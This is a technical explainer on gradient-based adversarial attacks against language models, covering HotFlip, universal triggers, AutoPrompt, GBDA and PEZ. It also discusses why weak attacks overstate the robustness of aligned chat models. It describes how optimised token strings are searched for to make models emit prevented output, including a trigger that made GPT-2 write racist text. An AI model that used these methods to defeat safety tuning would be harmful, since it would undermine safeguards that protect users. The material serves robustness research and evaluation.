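# Why older text attacks failed on aligned chat models, and what that failure showed

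## What a failed attack can and cannot show

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input constructed to make the model produce output its developers tried to prevent. People write many of these inputs by hand, through trial and error. Between 2017 and spring 2023, researchers also published programs that search for them automatically: HotFlip, universal triggers, AutoPrompt, GBDA, PEZ and ARCA. These programs had some success against text classifiers and small language models. But in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran ARCA and GBDA against Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid toxic output, and the programs found almost no successful attacks.

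That result has two possible explanations. The tuning may have made Vicuna robust, leaving few or no inputs that could break it, in which case the developers of chat models had already solved a hard security problem more or less by accident. Or such inputs may have existed and the programs missed them, in which case the developers had learned that the attacks were weak but very little about their models.

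### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and very little to "of". To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. After "all" is appended, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Chatbots answer questions the same way, because an answer is a likely continuation of a question.

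An attacker runs this in reverse: fix the output first, then look for an input that makes it likely. Call the input x and the desired output, the target string, t₁, t₂, …, tₘ. The attacker scores each candidate input with a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces the whole target. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write it in essentially this form:

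L(x) = −log [ p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₘ | x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁) ]

In the example above, the target "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, which gives a loss of 1.08 with natural logarithms. A target the model is certain to produce has a loss of 0, and one with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. The attack changes x until the loss is low enough that the model produces the string.

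The target string stands in for what the attacker wants, a harmful answer in any wording. Carlini and colleagues targeted a short harmful opening because scoring a complete answer would have meant generating it token by token and then computing backwards through every step. They found that a model that began with harmful text usually continued it. The shortcut is reasonable, but failing to produce one particular opening does not show that the model cannot be made to produce a different harmful one.

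To lower the loss efficiently, the attacker needs the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its calculations. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a fixed list of numbers that stands for that token. Every later step is smooth arithmetic, so anyone who has the weights can compute a gradient. The gradient shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall if any one number in the embeddings increased very slightly.

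This is called white-box access, and all six of the older methods rely on it. Security researchers deliberately grant it to the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) invoke Kerckhoffs' principle in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The principle, which dates from 1883, is that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

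### What alignment training changes

A model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict large amounts of text, is not yet a chat model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with unrelated news items and what looks like a search query. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

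The further training mainly takes two forms. In instruction tuning, developers train the model to predict, token by token, good responses to example instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's judgements about which responses are better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its responses highly. In this literature, "aligned" means only that developers have tuned the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests.

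Both procedures shift probabilities. After tuning, the model is likely to refuse a harmful request, but the probability that it complies stays above zero. Developers tune on the sorts of prompt that people write, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the techniques make no specific allowance for optimised inputs. Polite behaviour on ordinary prompts therefore does not show whether some odd string of tokens would make compliance likely again.

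### Why text is harder to search than images

Researchers had been asking the same question about image classifiers for a decade, with much better tools. A picture is a grid of brightness values, and a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 of them. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to all 3,072 values and moves every one of them a little in the direction that makes the error larger:

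x ← Proj( x + α · sign(∇L) )

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any pixel that has changed too much back within the allowed limit. A common limit is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 brightness levels out of 256, which is too small a change for a person to notice. The attacker repeats the step a few hundred or a few thousand times. Each intermediate result is a valid image, so progress accumulates smoothly.

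An attacker cannot change a token slightly. For example, no token lies a tiny step away from "thanks". With white-box access, an attacker can follow the gradient through the space of embeddings, but the point they reach will almost certainly match no token, so nobody can type it into a chat window. The attacker can only swap one token for another. The gradient describes the effect of a vanishingly small step, and a swap is a jump, so the gradient can suggest which swap might help but may be wrong. The text attacks published from 2017 onwards are mostly different ways of handling this problem.

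Testing every possible attack is also infeasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁰, possible 20-token attacks, so a search that tests a million of them covers one part in 10⁸⁴. Brute force can test all two-token attacks, of which there are about a billion, but every additional token multiplies the number by 32,000. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness of automatic attacks on language models to this exponential growth and to the poor fit of gradient methods to discrete text.

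The number of possible strings does not show how robust a model is. Even if only one string in a billion broke a model, about 10⁸¹ twenty-token strings would still break it. Zou and colleagues say that discrete input limits how much an attacker can vary the input and seems to make the search computationally difficult. The first effect could mean that fewer successful inputs exist, while the second means only that they are harder to find. An experimenter whose attack fails cannot tell which effect was responsible.

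### What a null result is worth

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be beaten, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A successful attack is also easy to verify, since anyone can feed the same input to the same model and check the output. A failed attack shows only that this method, with this many tokens and this much computing time, did not find a working input.

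Carlini and colleagues, in their 2019 guide, call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and they give an example of how little a clean test record can show. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a tester who tries a million has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the results will nearly always match those of a perfect system. An attacker who deliberately looks for failures is far more likely to find one than a random tester, but only if the attacker's method is good.

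In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) put this into symbols. Let L be the model's average loss, a measure of its error, on the worst input (the one with the highest loss) in the neighbourhood of each test example. Nobody can compute L exactly, so papers report L̂, the average loss on the inputs the chosen attack found. No attack can do more damage than the worst input, so L̂ is never larger than L, and any error makes the model look more robust than it is. Testing on more examples does not help, because the gap is a bias, not noise. Uesato and colleagues call the gap L − L̂ the model's *obscurity* to that attack.

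One image defence in their study kept 75% accuracy under the attack from its original evaluation but fell to 0% under a stronger one, so its apparent robustness was due entirely to obscurity. They suggest that evaluators ask whether the test would have detected successful adversarial inputs if the model had any.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) goes further and puts the burden of proof on the defender. It argues that readers should presume a defence not robust until its evaluation convinces them, just as they presume a theorem unproved until the proof holds up. On this view, a critic can point to a flaw in the evaluation without producing a working attack.

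Taken to the extreme, this standard is impossible to meet, because nobody can run every attack, including those not yet invented. Failed attacks therefore have to count as some evidence of robustness. How much they count depends on the attack's power, the probability that it finds a successful input when one exists. A failure is strong evidence when the attack rarely misses and very weak evidence when it usually does. Carlini and colleagues estimated the power of the text attacks in the same 2023 paper that reported the failures.

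### The precedent from image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. The gradient was missing, random or numerically useless, so attacks that follow gradients stalled even though the vulnerable inputs were still there. Using attacks built to get around this, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

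One of the six, thermometer encoding, resembles the case of text. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The classifier's input is then discrete, and ordinary gradient descent no longer applies. The designers therefore built an attack for discrete inputs, and their best model kept 80% accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues used the true encoding to compute the classifier's output but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below what the same training achieved without the encoding. The discrete input had blocked one search method but provided almost no protection. The parallel with text is imperfect because the attacker could still adjust the continuous pixels underneath the encoding, and a chat model's input has no such layer.

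Another of the six defenses randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over a wider range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over samples of the random changes and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

Adversarial training was one of the two approaches that did not rely on the trick. It generates attacks during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues attacked it and could not invalidate the claims made for it, though these were modest, at 47% accuracy on small colour pictures under attack. A failed attack can therefore sometimes reflect real robustness.

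After 2018, researchers tested almost every new defence with what they presented as an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned for that particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and broke them all. The necessary tools already existed, so Tramèr and colleagues judged the fault in the original evaluations to be "methodological rather than technical". Often a team had taken an attack adapted to an earlier defence and reused it unchanged on its own. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

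Across the two studies, 20 of 22 defences were at least partly broken. These defences were not a random sample, and the two teams shared a member, Nicholas Carlini, who also led the 2023 work on chat models. Still, the pattern has persisted. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, by 2022 only adversarial training and its variants had held up among defences without a formal guarantee. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a standard package of attacks succeeded 52% of the time against a new image defence, and an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

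Research on image attacks also produced simple ways to spot a faulty test, but they help less with text. If an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, something has blocked the gradients. If an attacker who can change the picture without limit still fails, the test is certainly faulty, because that attacker could simply substitute a picture of something else. The same check is not conclusive for a chat model. Schwinn and colleagues observe that, as of early 2025, even attackers free to write anything could not break the models without considerable manual effort, so a text attack that fails with no limits on it may or may not be a bad attack.

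Standard image attacks almost always broke undefended classifiers, so when one failed against a defended classifier, the defence had changed something, even if only the gradients. Automatic text attacks, however, often fail against undefended models, so when one fails on an aligned chat model, the alignment training may have had nothing to do with it.

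## Token-swapping attacks on classifiers and small language models, 2017 to 2020

Finding the best token swap by testing every one takes many runs of the model. A 200-character news story written in a 70-character alphabet allows 13,800 single-character swaps, and an attack usually needs several swaps in a row. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of every possible single swap from one gradient. Universal triggers and AutoPrompt use the same method, as does the attack that eventually worked on chat models in 2023.

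### Guessing the effect of a swap

Suppose the attacker wants to replace one token. Write e_old for its embedding, e_new for the embedding of a candidate replacement, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. HotFlip's estimate is

estimated change in loss = (e_new − e_old) · g

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The bracket is the jump from the old token to the new one, and g is the slope of the loss at the starting point, so the result is how much the loss would change if the slope stayed constant over the whole jump. Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives g. After that, each candidate takes a single dot product, so the attacker can score the entire vocabulary at every position.

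Ebrahimi and colleagues were attacking classifiers, so they looked for the swap with the largest predicted rise in the loss of the correct answer. An attacker who wants the model to produce a target string can use the same formula to find the swap with the largest predicted fall in that string's loss.

HotFlip represents a character as a row of zeros with a single one in the position for that character. Replacing a with b subtracts 1 at a and adds 1 at b, so the estimated effect of the swap is the gradient at b minus the gradient at a. AutoPrompt takes its gradient at the token's embedding instead. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that looking up a token's embedding is equivalent to multiplying its row by the table of embeddings. By the chain rule, the two methods therefore give the same estimate. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) present the choice of gradient as a difference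 between the methods in *GlitchMiner*, but it cannot change how candidates are ranked. The important difference is how many candidates each method goes on to test.

### Where the guess goes wrong

The estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in a function from its slope. It leaves out the next term, ½ dᵀHd, where d is the jump and H describes how the slope changes from place to place. That term grows with the square of the jump's length.

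A toy example shows the damage, using embeddings of two numbers instead of hundreds. The current token, A, sits at (1, 1), where the loss is 5.0 and the gradient is (−2, −1), so the loss falls as either number increases. The attacker wants the lowest loss and has three candidates to replace A. The true losses in the last column are invented; a real attacker would have to run the model to learn them.

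| Candidate | Embedding | Jump from A | Estimated change | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) | −1.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| C | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | −7.0 | −2.0 | 6.2 |
| D | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | +1.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |

For C, the calculation is 3 × (−2) + 1 × (−1) = −7. The estimate ranks C first, B second and D last, which is the reverse of the true order. An attacker who trusts the estimate swaps in C, and the loss rises from 5.0 to 6.2.

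B is close to A, so the predicted loss for B is nearly right. Towards C, the loss falls and then rises again, but the slope at A doesn't reflect the later rise. The predicted loss for C is negative, which is impossible for a negative log-probability. Towards D, the loss rises at first and then falls steeply, so the estimate for D is higher than the loss at A, even though D is the best candidate of the three.

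Researchers have since measured how well the gradient ranks token swaps. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) attacked search systems that match queries to passages by comparing embeddings. The swap the gradient ranked first was actually the best one only 9% of the time, but the best swap was in its top ten 58% of the time. Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. When they drew candidates from the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest, the swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the ranks, though the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top. When they drew from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens helped more often. The gradient estimate also undervalued punctuation and formatting tokens.

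Neither measurement comes from a chat model, so the percentages may not carry over. Both suggest that the estimate is reasonable for shortlisting tokens but poor for picking the best one. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to the long jumps between tokens and score only the 32 tokens nearest to the current one. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), who introduced ARCA in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, also write that such estimates "degrade with distance", and ARCA averages several of them.

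### Changing letters in news stories

HotFlip's main target was a neural network that reads a news story character by character and files it under World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. One change is often not enough, so HotFlip runs a beam search, which keeps several partly edited versions of the story instead of one. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept ten. For each version the program computes a fresh gradient and estimates the effect of every further flip. It adds each estimate to that version's running total and keeps the ten best totals. After three flips c₁, c₂ and c₃ the total is

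score = est(c₁, at x₀) + est(c₂, at x₁) + est(c₃, at x₂)

where x₀ is the original story, x₁ the story after the first flip and x₂ the story after the second. The program can also insert or delete a character, which it treats as a run of flips because every later character in the word moves along by one place.

With ten versions and eight flips, the search needs about 80 forward and 80 backward runs of the model. Testing every change exactly at each step would take around 1.1 million forward runs for the 200-character story above. But the search's score is made up entirely of estimates, so their errors add up.

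The errors hardly mattered on this target. In one example, changing a single letter switched the classifier's label for a story from World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%. Ebrahimi and colleagues let the program change up to 10% of a story's characters, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence. When they counted any mistake made with more than 50% confidence, the program changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. The changes affected human readers much less, lowering their median accuracy at sorting the stories from 87.49% to 85.71%.

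The word-level version of HotFlip did far worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative, and they accepted a swap only if the new word had a similar embedding, was the same part of speech and did not replace a common function word. They obtained adversarial examples for 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had got right. They attributed the low number to their rules, which they needed because swapping "good" for "bad" changes a review's meaning. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) used HotFlip on another sentiment classifier and counted only how many swaps it took to change the prediction. One swap was enough for 31.7% of the inputs. The classifiers differ, so the comparison is rough, but the 2% success rate clearly did not mean that sentiment classifiers were robust.

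HotFlip did not have to make a model write anything in these experiments. Its designers soon extended it to machine translation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, a survey by Huq and Pervin (2020), reports that this version tried to remove one chosen word from a translation or insert one. Attackers were not yet trying to make a model write a whole sentence of their choosing.

### One phrase for every input

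HotFlip edits one text at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single short phrase that would cause the same error on any input. They called it a universal trigger. Anyone could paste such a phrase in front of a text without access to the model, and since the phrase does not depend on the text, it reveals something about the model's general habits. Formally, the search minimises the average loss over a whole dataset:

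minimise, over triggers t, the average over inputs x of L(target | t followed by x)

The program starts with a placeholder trigger, such as the word "the" repeated three times. It puts the trigger in front of each input in a batch, computes the gradient for each trigger position and averages it over the batch. It then scores the vocabulary with HotFlip's formula. This scoring took less time than one forward pass on every model that Wallace and colleagues attacked.

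The program runs the model on each of the 20 to 100 best-scoring tokens and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss on the batch, whereas HotFlip acts on the estimate. It works through the trigger from left to right, and for some tasks it keeps a small beam of alternatives. In an appendix, Wallace and colleagues report that testing more candidates greatly improved their results. The beam did little for classifiers but helped a lot on reading comprehension.

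They tried the method on four tasks.

| Task | Model | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | Recurrent network | 3 words | Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1% |
| Does sentence two follow from sentence one? | Small attention network | 1 word | 99.43% of true "follows" pairs became "contradicts" |
| Answering questions about a paragraph | BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model | 10 tokens, including the planted answer | 48.3% of "who" questions got the planted answer |
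| Continuing a text | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 6 tokens | 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement |

The attack in the last row is the closest precursor to the attacks on chat models. GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, continued whatever text it received. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements, averaging ten words, and searched for a trigger that raised the probability of all of them. The trigger was nonsense, though one of its tokens named a racial group. By their hand count, 98 of 100 samples were racial or offensive in some way. The group's name alone did not explain this, since prompting with only that word produced explicit racism in 2 of 100 samples. The same trigger worked on a GPT-2 model about three times the size, where 58 of 100 samples were explicitly racist.

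Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, independently reran the method with eight-word triggers, which cut accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.57% to 2.85%. They also noticed that the triggers were conspicuous. The words in one of the original triggers appeared 14 times on average in the review data, compared with 6,700 times for words in ordinary reviews, so a simple frequency check would catch them.

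Wallace and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 produce any text similar in content to their targets, rather than one particular sentence. They write in a footnote that a strong language model continues the user's text grammatically, which makes it "impossible to generate one specific target no matter the input". For each target token with probability p, they minimise log(1 − p) instead of −log p. Raising p from one in a million to one in ten thousand lowers −log p by 4.6 but lowers log(1 − p) by only about 0.0001, so their loss gives the search almost no incentive to make a very unlikely token somewhat more likely. That does no harm when many outputs will do and some are already fairly likely, but it would be a serious problem for an attacker who needs one fixed and very improbable string.

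### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, did not set out to attack anything. They wanted to find out what pretrained models know. Their models, BERT and RoBERTa, fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text, so a question to them takes the form of a sentence with a gap. Results depend heavily on the wording, and people are not very good at guessing which wording works. AutoPrompt searches for it. It adds a few trigger tokens to every input and changes them one at a time:

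1. Pick one trigger position. On a batch of examples, compute the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct answer with respect to the embedding at that position.
2. Score every token in the vocabulary by e_new · g and keep the top k, with k set to 10 or 100. The old embedding has dropped out of the formula because it shifts every candidate's score by the same amount.
3. Put each of the k tokens into the prompt in turn, run the model on a second batch and keep the token that gives the correct answers the highest probability.

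The program repeats these steps, checks each new prompt on held-out data and returns the best prompt it saw.

In the toy example, a shortlist of two would contain C and B. The exact test gives their true losses as 6.2 and 4.1, so the program picks B and the loss falls from 5.0 to 4.1. It never tests D, which has the lowest loss. Exact testing corrects the estimate's mistakes within the shortlist but cannot recover good tokens the estimate left out. AutoPrompt also runs all of a round's exact tests on one position picked beforehand. Zou and colleagues later found that this design choice matters a great deal on chat models.

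With three to six AutoPrompt trigger tokens and no further training, RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. The gap was wider for BERT, at 82.3% against 63.2%. Searching over the settings for this task took two days on eight graphics cards. On a test of factual knowledge, BERT had to fill in the missing name in statements such as where a person was born. It ranked the right answer first 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt's seven-token prompts, 31.1% with handwritten prompts, and 34.1% with the best single prompts from an earlier automatic method.

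On two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and recognising that one sentence implies another, neither AutoPrompt nor handwritten prompts did much better than chance. Shin and colleagues did not conclude that BERT lacked these abilities. They treat any prompt's score as a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a better prompt might always exist, and they describe their greedy search as "sometimes brittle". Uesato and colleagues had urged the same caution on people who test image classifiers, and here it applies to a search for good behaviour.

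AutoPrompt also sought correct answers, which pretraining had already made fairly likely, and each answer filled a single blank. Shin and colleagues say the method extends easily to models that write text from left to right, but they did not test it on any.

### How easy the targets were

An attacker has to change only one prediction to fool a classifier. Suppose a two-way sentiment classifier is 99% sure a review is positive. The wrong label has a probability of 0.01, a loss of 4.6, and the attack succeeds once that probability passes 0.5, a loss of 0.69. If the classifier sorts news into four categories, any of the three wrong ones will do. Making a language model write a specific ten-token string is harder. If each token has a probability of 0.01 given the ones before it, the string's loss starts at 46, and a model that always writes its most likely next token will produce the string only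 if all ten tokens become the most likely at their positions.

Successful inputs were also plentiful, so a search could miss most of them and still succeed nearly every time. When Wallace and colleagues restarted their search from different random triggers, the runs ended at similar losses, which they took to mean that many effective triggers exist. The sentence-pair task hardly required a search. The dataset's contradictory pairs use certain words unusually often, and the classifiers had learned to rely on those words. Wallace and colleagues looked up the words most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data and put one of them in front of each second sentence. Without using any gradients, this reduced accuracy on the "follows" pairs to below 4% for each of the three words they report.

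Most research of the period had similar targets. Huq and Pervin tabulate twelve attacks that change characters or words, of which ten target classifiers and two target translation systems.

GPT-2 was a harder target than a classifier because it could write anything, but no one had trained it to refuse. Carlini and colleagues, who later used it as a comparison, describe it as "neither trained to act as a chatbot, nor to be aligned". It had learned to imitate text from the internet, some of which is racist, so it could already produce racist text and the trigger only had to make that more likely. Wallace and colleagues also measured their 63% with the trigger as the entire prompt, so the model began writing right after the attacker's last token. Carlini and colleagues note that control over the tokens just before the output makes an attack much easier. A chat application removes that control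 by inserting its own marker between the user's message and the model's reply.

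## Continuous search and prompt reversal, 2021 to spring 2023

HotFlip and AutoPrompt change text one whole token at a time and use the gradient only to guess which swap will help. In 2021 a team at Facebook AI Research tried to avoid this guessing with GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which lets each position in a text hold a blend of tokens that an attacker can adjust continuously, like the brightness of a pixel. PEZ, from early 2023, also searches among continuous values but computes its gradients only at real tokens. ARCA, which followed soon after, went back to swapping tokens, with better estimates of what each swap would do.

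### Blends of tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, describe the attacker's text as a table. It has one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns each row into probabilities that add up to 1. A language model normally looks up the embedding of a single token at each position. GBDA feeds it a weighted average of all the embeddings instead:

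e(π) = π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + … + π_V e_V

Here π_j is the probability of token j, e_j is its embedding and V is the size of the vocabulary. If one token has probability 1, the average is that token's embedding, so ordinary text is a special case. This replacement, called a continuous relaxation, makes the loss a smooth function of the table, so gradient descent can adjust every entry slightly at each step. For a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 32,000, the table has 640,000 entries.

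### The rounding problem

The attacker eventually has to turn each blend back into one real token, but a blend that works well may have no real token near it that works.

A toy example shows this with embeddings that are single numbers. The vocabulary has three tokens, P at 0, R at 3.5 and Q at 5. The loss at z is 0.2 + (z − 2)², which is lowest at z = 2. A blend of 60% P and 40% Q reaches this minimum, since 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.

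| Input | Location z | Loss | Probability of the target string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% P, 40% Q | 2 | 0.2 | 82% |
| P alone | 0 | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| R alone | 3.5 | 2.45 | 8.6% |
| Q alone | 5 | 9.2 | 0.01% |

The gradient at the blend is zero, so gradient descent stops there. If the attacker then keeps the token with the most weight, which is P, the probability of the target falls from 82% to 1.5%. Picking the real token nearest to the blend gives R, which is better but still fails more than nine times in ten. In a longer prompt, every position has to change at once, and each change alters the effect of the others.

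Real models have this problem too. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tuned continuous prompts, which are lists of embeddings that gradient descent can set to any values. They tuned each prompt to make GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) perform a classification task, while a penalty pulled the prompt towards a text unrelated to the task. Averaged over five tasks and 62 such texts, the prompts lost less than 2% of the accuracy of the best prompts tuned without the penalty, yet rounding each to its nearest tokens gave back the unrelated text almost word for word. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

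Khashabi and colleagues' explanation is that every token is surrounded by a region of the embedding space in which every point rounds to that token, and a deep network can respond very differently to different points in the same region. The argument also covers GBDA's table, because a set of token probabilities also specifies a point in the space. But they pulled their prompts towards irrelevant text on purpose, so their result shows that such misleading prompts exist all over the space, but not how often an ordinary search ends up at one.

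Later work also found that a model can be very easy to break with continuous inputs, which alone does not show whether any typed text would break it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), attackers who could set a few embeddings freely succeeded nearly every time, and the embeddings they found grew to more than 1,000 times the length of the originals. The attack in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) needs only one optimised embedding, but converting it into real tokens usually introduced more error than the attack could tolerate. Relaxations that worked better than the early ones, such as the one in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024), explicitly control this error during the search.

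### How GBDA handles rounding

GBDA tries to avoid bad blends by treating the table as a set of instructions for drawing random texts. The goal is a table whose texts have a low loss on average:

minimise, over tables Θ, the average loss of texts drawn from Θ

In the toy example, sampling from the 60/40 row produces P 60% of the time and Q 40% of the time. The average loss of those draws is 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 9.2 = 6.2, so a row that did very well as a blend does poorly when sampled. The lowest possible average loss is 2.45, from a row with all its weight on R.

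Drawing a token is a jump, however, and a jump has no gradient. GBDA gets around this with a method from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It starts from an exact recipe for drawing a token at random: add a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability, and take the token with the highest total. The draws come out in the right proportions if each random number is g = −log(−log u), with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces "take the highest" with a smooth version:

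weight of token j = exp((θ_j + g_j) / T) / Σ_v exp((θ_v + g_v) / T)

The θ values are the entries in one row of the table, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the g values are random, so the program can compute gradients with respect to θ as usual.

T is a temperature that controls how close each draw comes to a single token. Without the noise, a 60/40 row stays at 60/40 when T is 1, becomes about 69/31 at 0.5 and about 98/2 at 0.1. Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which low temperatures make the draws nearly real tokens but the gradients vary a lot from one draw to the next, while high temperatures make the gradients steadier but the model is responding to blends again. Some rounding error remains at any temperature above zero.

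Guo and colleagues recognised that a table with a low loss could still produce texts that fail. After the optimisation, they sampled up to 100 texts made of real tokens and tested each one, stopping as soon as the model made a mistake. They also added two penalties to the loss, one for text that is improbable under a language model and one for straying from the meaning of the original.

GBDA was tested on 1,000 inputs per task against versions of GPT-2, BERT and the multilingual XLM that had been fine-tuned as text classifiers. BERT's accuracy on news stories fell from 95.1% to 2.5%, and GPT-2's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 7.6%. Accuracy ended below 10% in almost every case, and a successful text took about 20 seconds to find. The attack also worked on models it had not been optimised for. Texts drawn from a probability table optimised on GPT-2 cut BERT's accuracy on news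 stories to 8.8%, with up to 1,000 draws allowed per story.

GBDA's targets were again classifiers, and it had the extra advantage of starting from the original text. Its initial table put a large value on each original token and zero everywhere else, so the search began near a real sentence and usually had to change only a few tokens to flip one prediction. Guo and colleagues did not test whether it could make a model write a chosen string from an arbitrary starting point. GBDA also cannot insert or delete tokens. About 2% of tokens changed when the team converted the text to characters and back to tokens. For example, "jui" and "cy" might become "juic" and "y". The attacks usually still worked after these changes.

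### PEZ

Like AutoPrompt, *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) searched for useful prompts. The simplest way to combine gradient descent with real tokens is to take a step, round to the nearest token, and repeat. In the toy example, a search that starts at P finds a gradient of −4. With a step size of 0.1 it moves to 0.4, where the nearest token is still P, so rounding returns it to P and every later step repeats the first. Wen and colleagues report that methods of this kind stall this way unless the experimenter tunes the step size carefully.

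Researchers who train networks with weights limited to a few values, such as −1 and 1, had already met this problem. They solved it by keeping a continuous copy of the weights on the side, where small updates can add up. PEZ does the same with a prompt:

1. Start the continuous copy at the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.
2. Find the real token nearest to each embedding in the copy, and run the model on those real tokens.
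3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the real tokens.
4. Apply the step to the continuous copy.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then round the copy one last time.

On the toy example, the copy moves from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.4. Before it reaches 2.0, the nearest token is P, so the gradient stays at −4 and the steps accumulate. At 2.0 the nearest token becomes R, and the model runs on R for the first time, with a loss of 2.45. The gradient at R is +3, which pushes the copy back to 1.7, where P is nearest again. The copy then moves back and forth across the boundary between P and R. PEZ has found the best real token, but the final rounding could give either one, depending on when the program stops.

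*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) reports this behaviour on a real task. PEZ's typical prompt during a run was much worse than those of the other methods tested, but its occasional best prompts were about as good, so the study kept the best prompt from each run. PEZ also shares HotFlip's weakness over long jumps, because its continuous copy of the prompt can be some distance from the real tokens where it computes the gradient. Unlike AutoPrompt, PEZ never checks whether its next token will lower the loss.

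#### Prompts for pictures

The main experiments in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* turned pictures into prompts. They used CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, which are similar when a caption fits a picture. PEZ searched for eight tokens whose list matched that of a given picture. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew new pictures from those tokens, and a larger CLIP model scored how closely the new pictures resembled the original.

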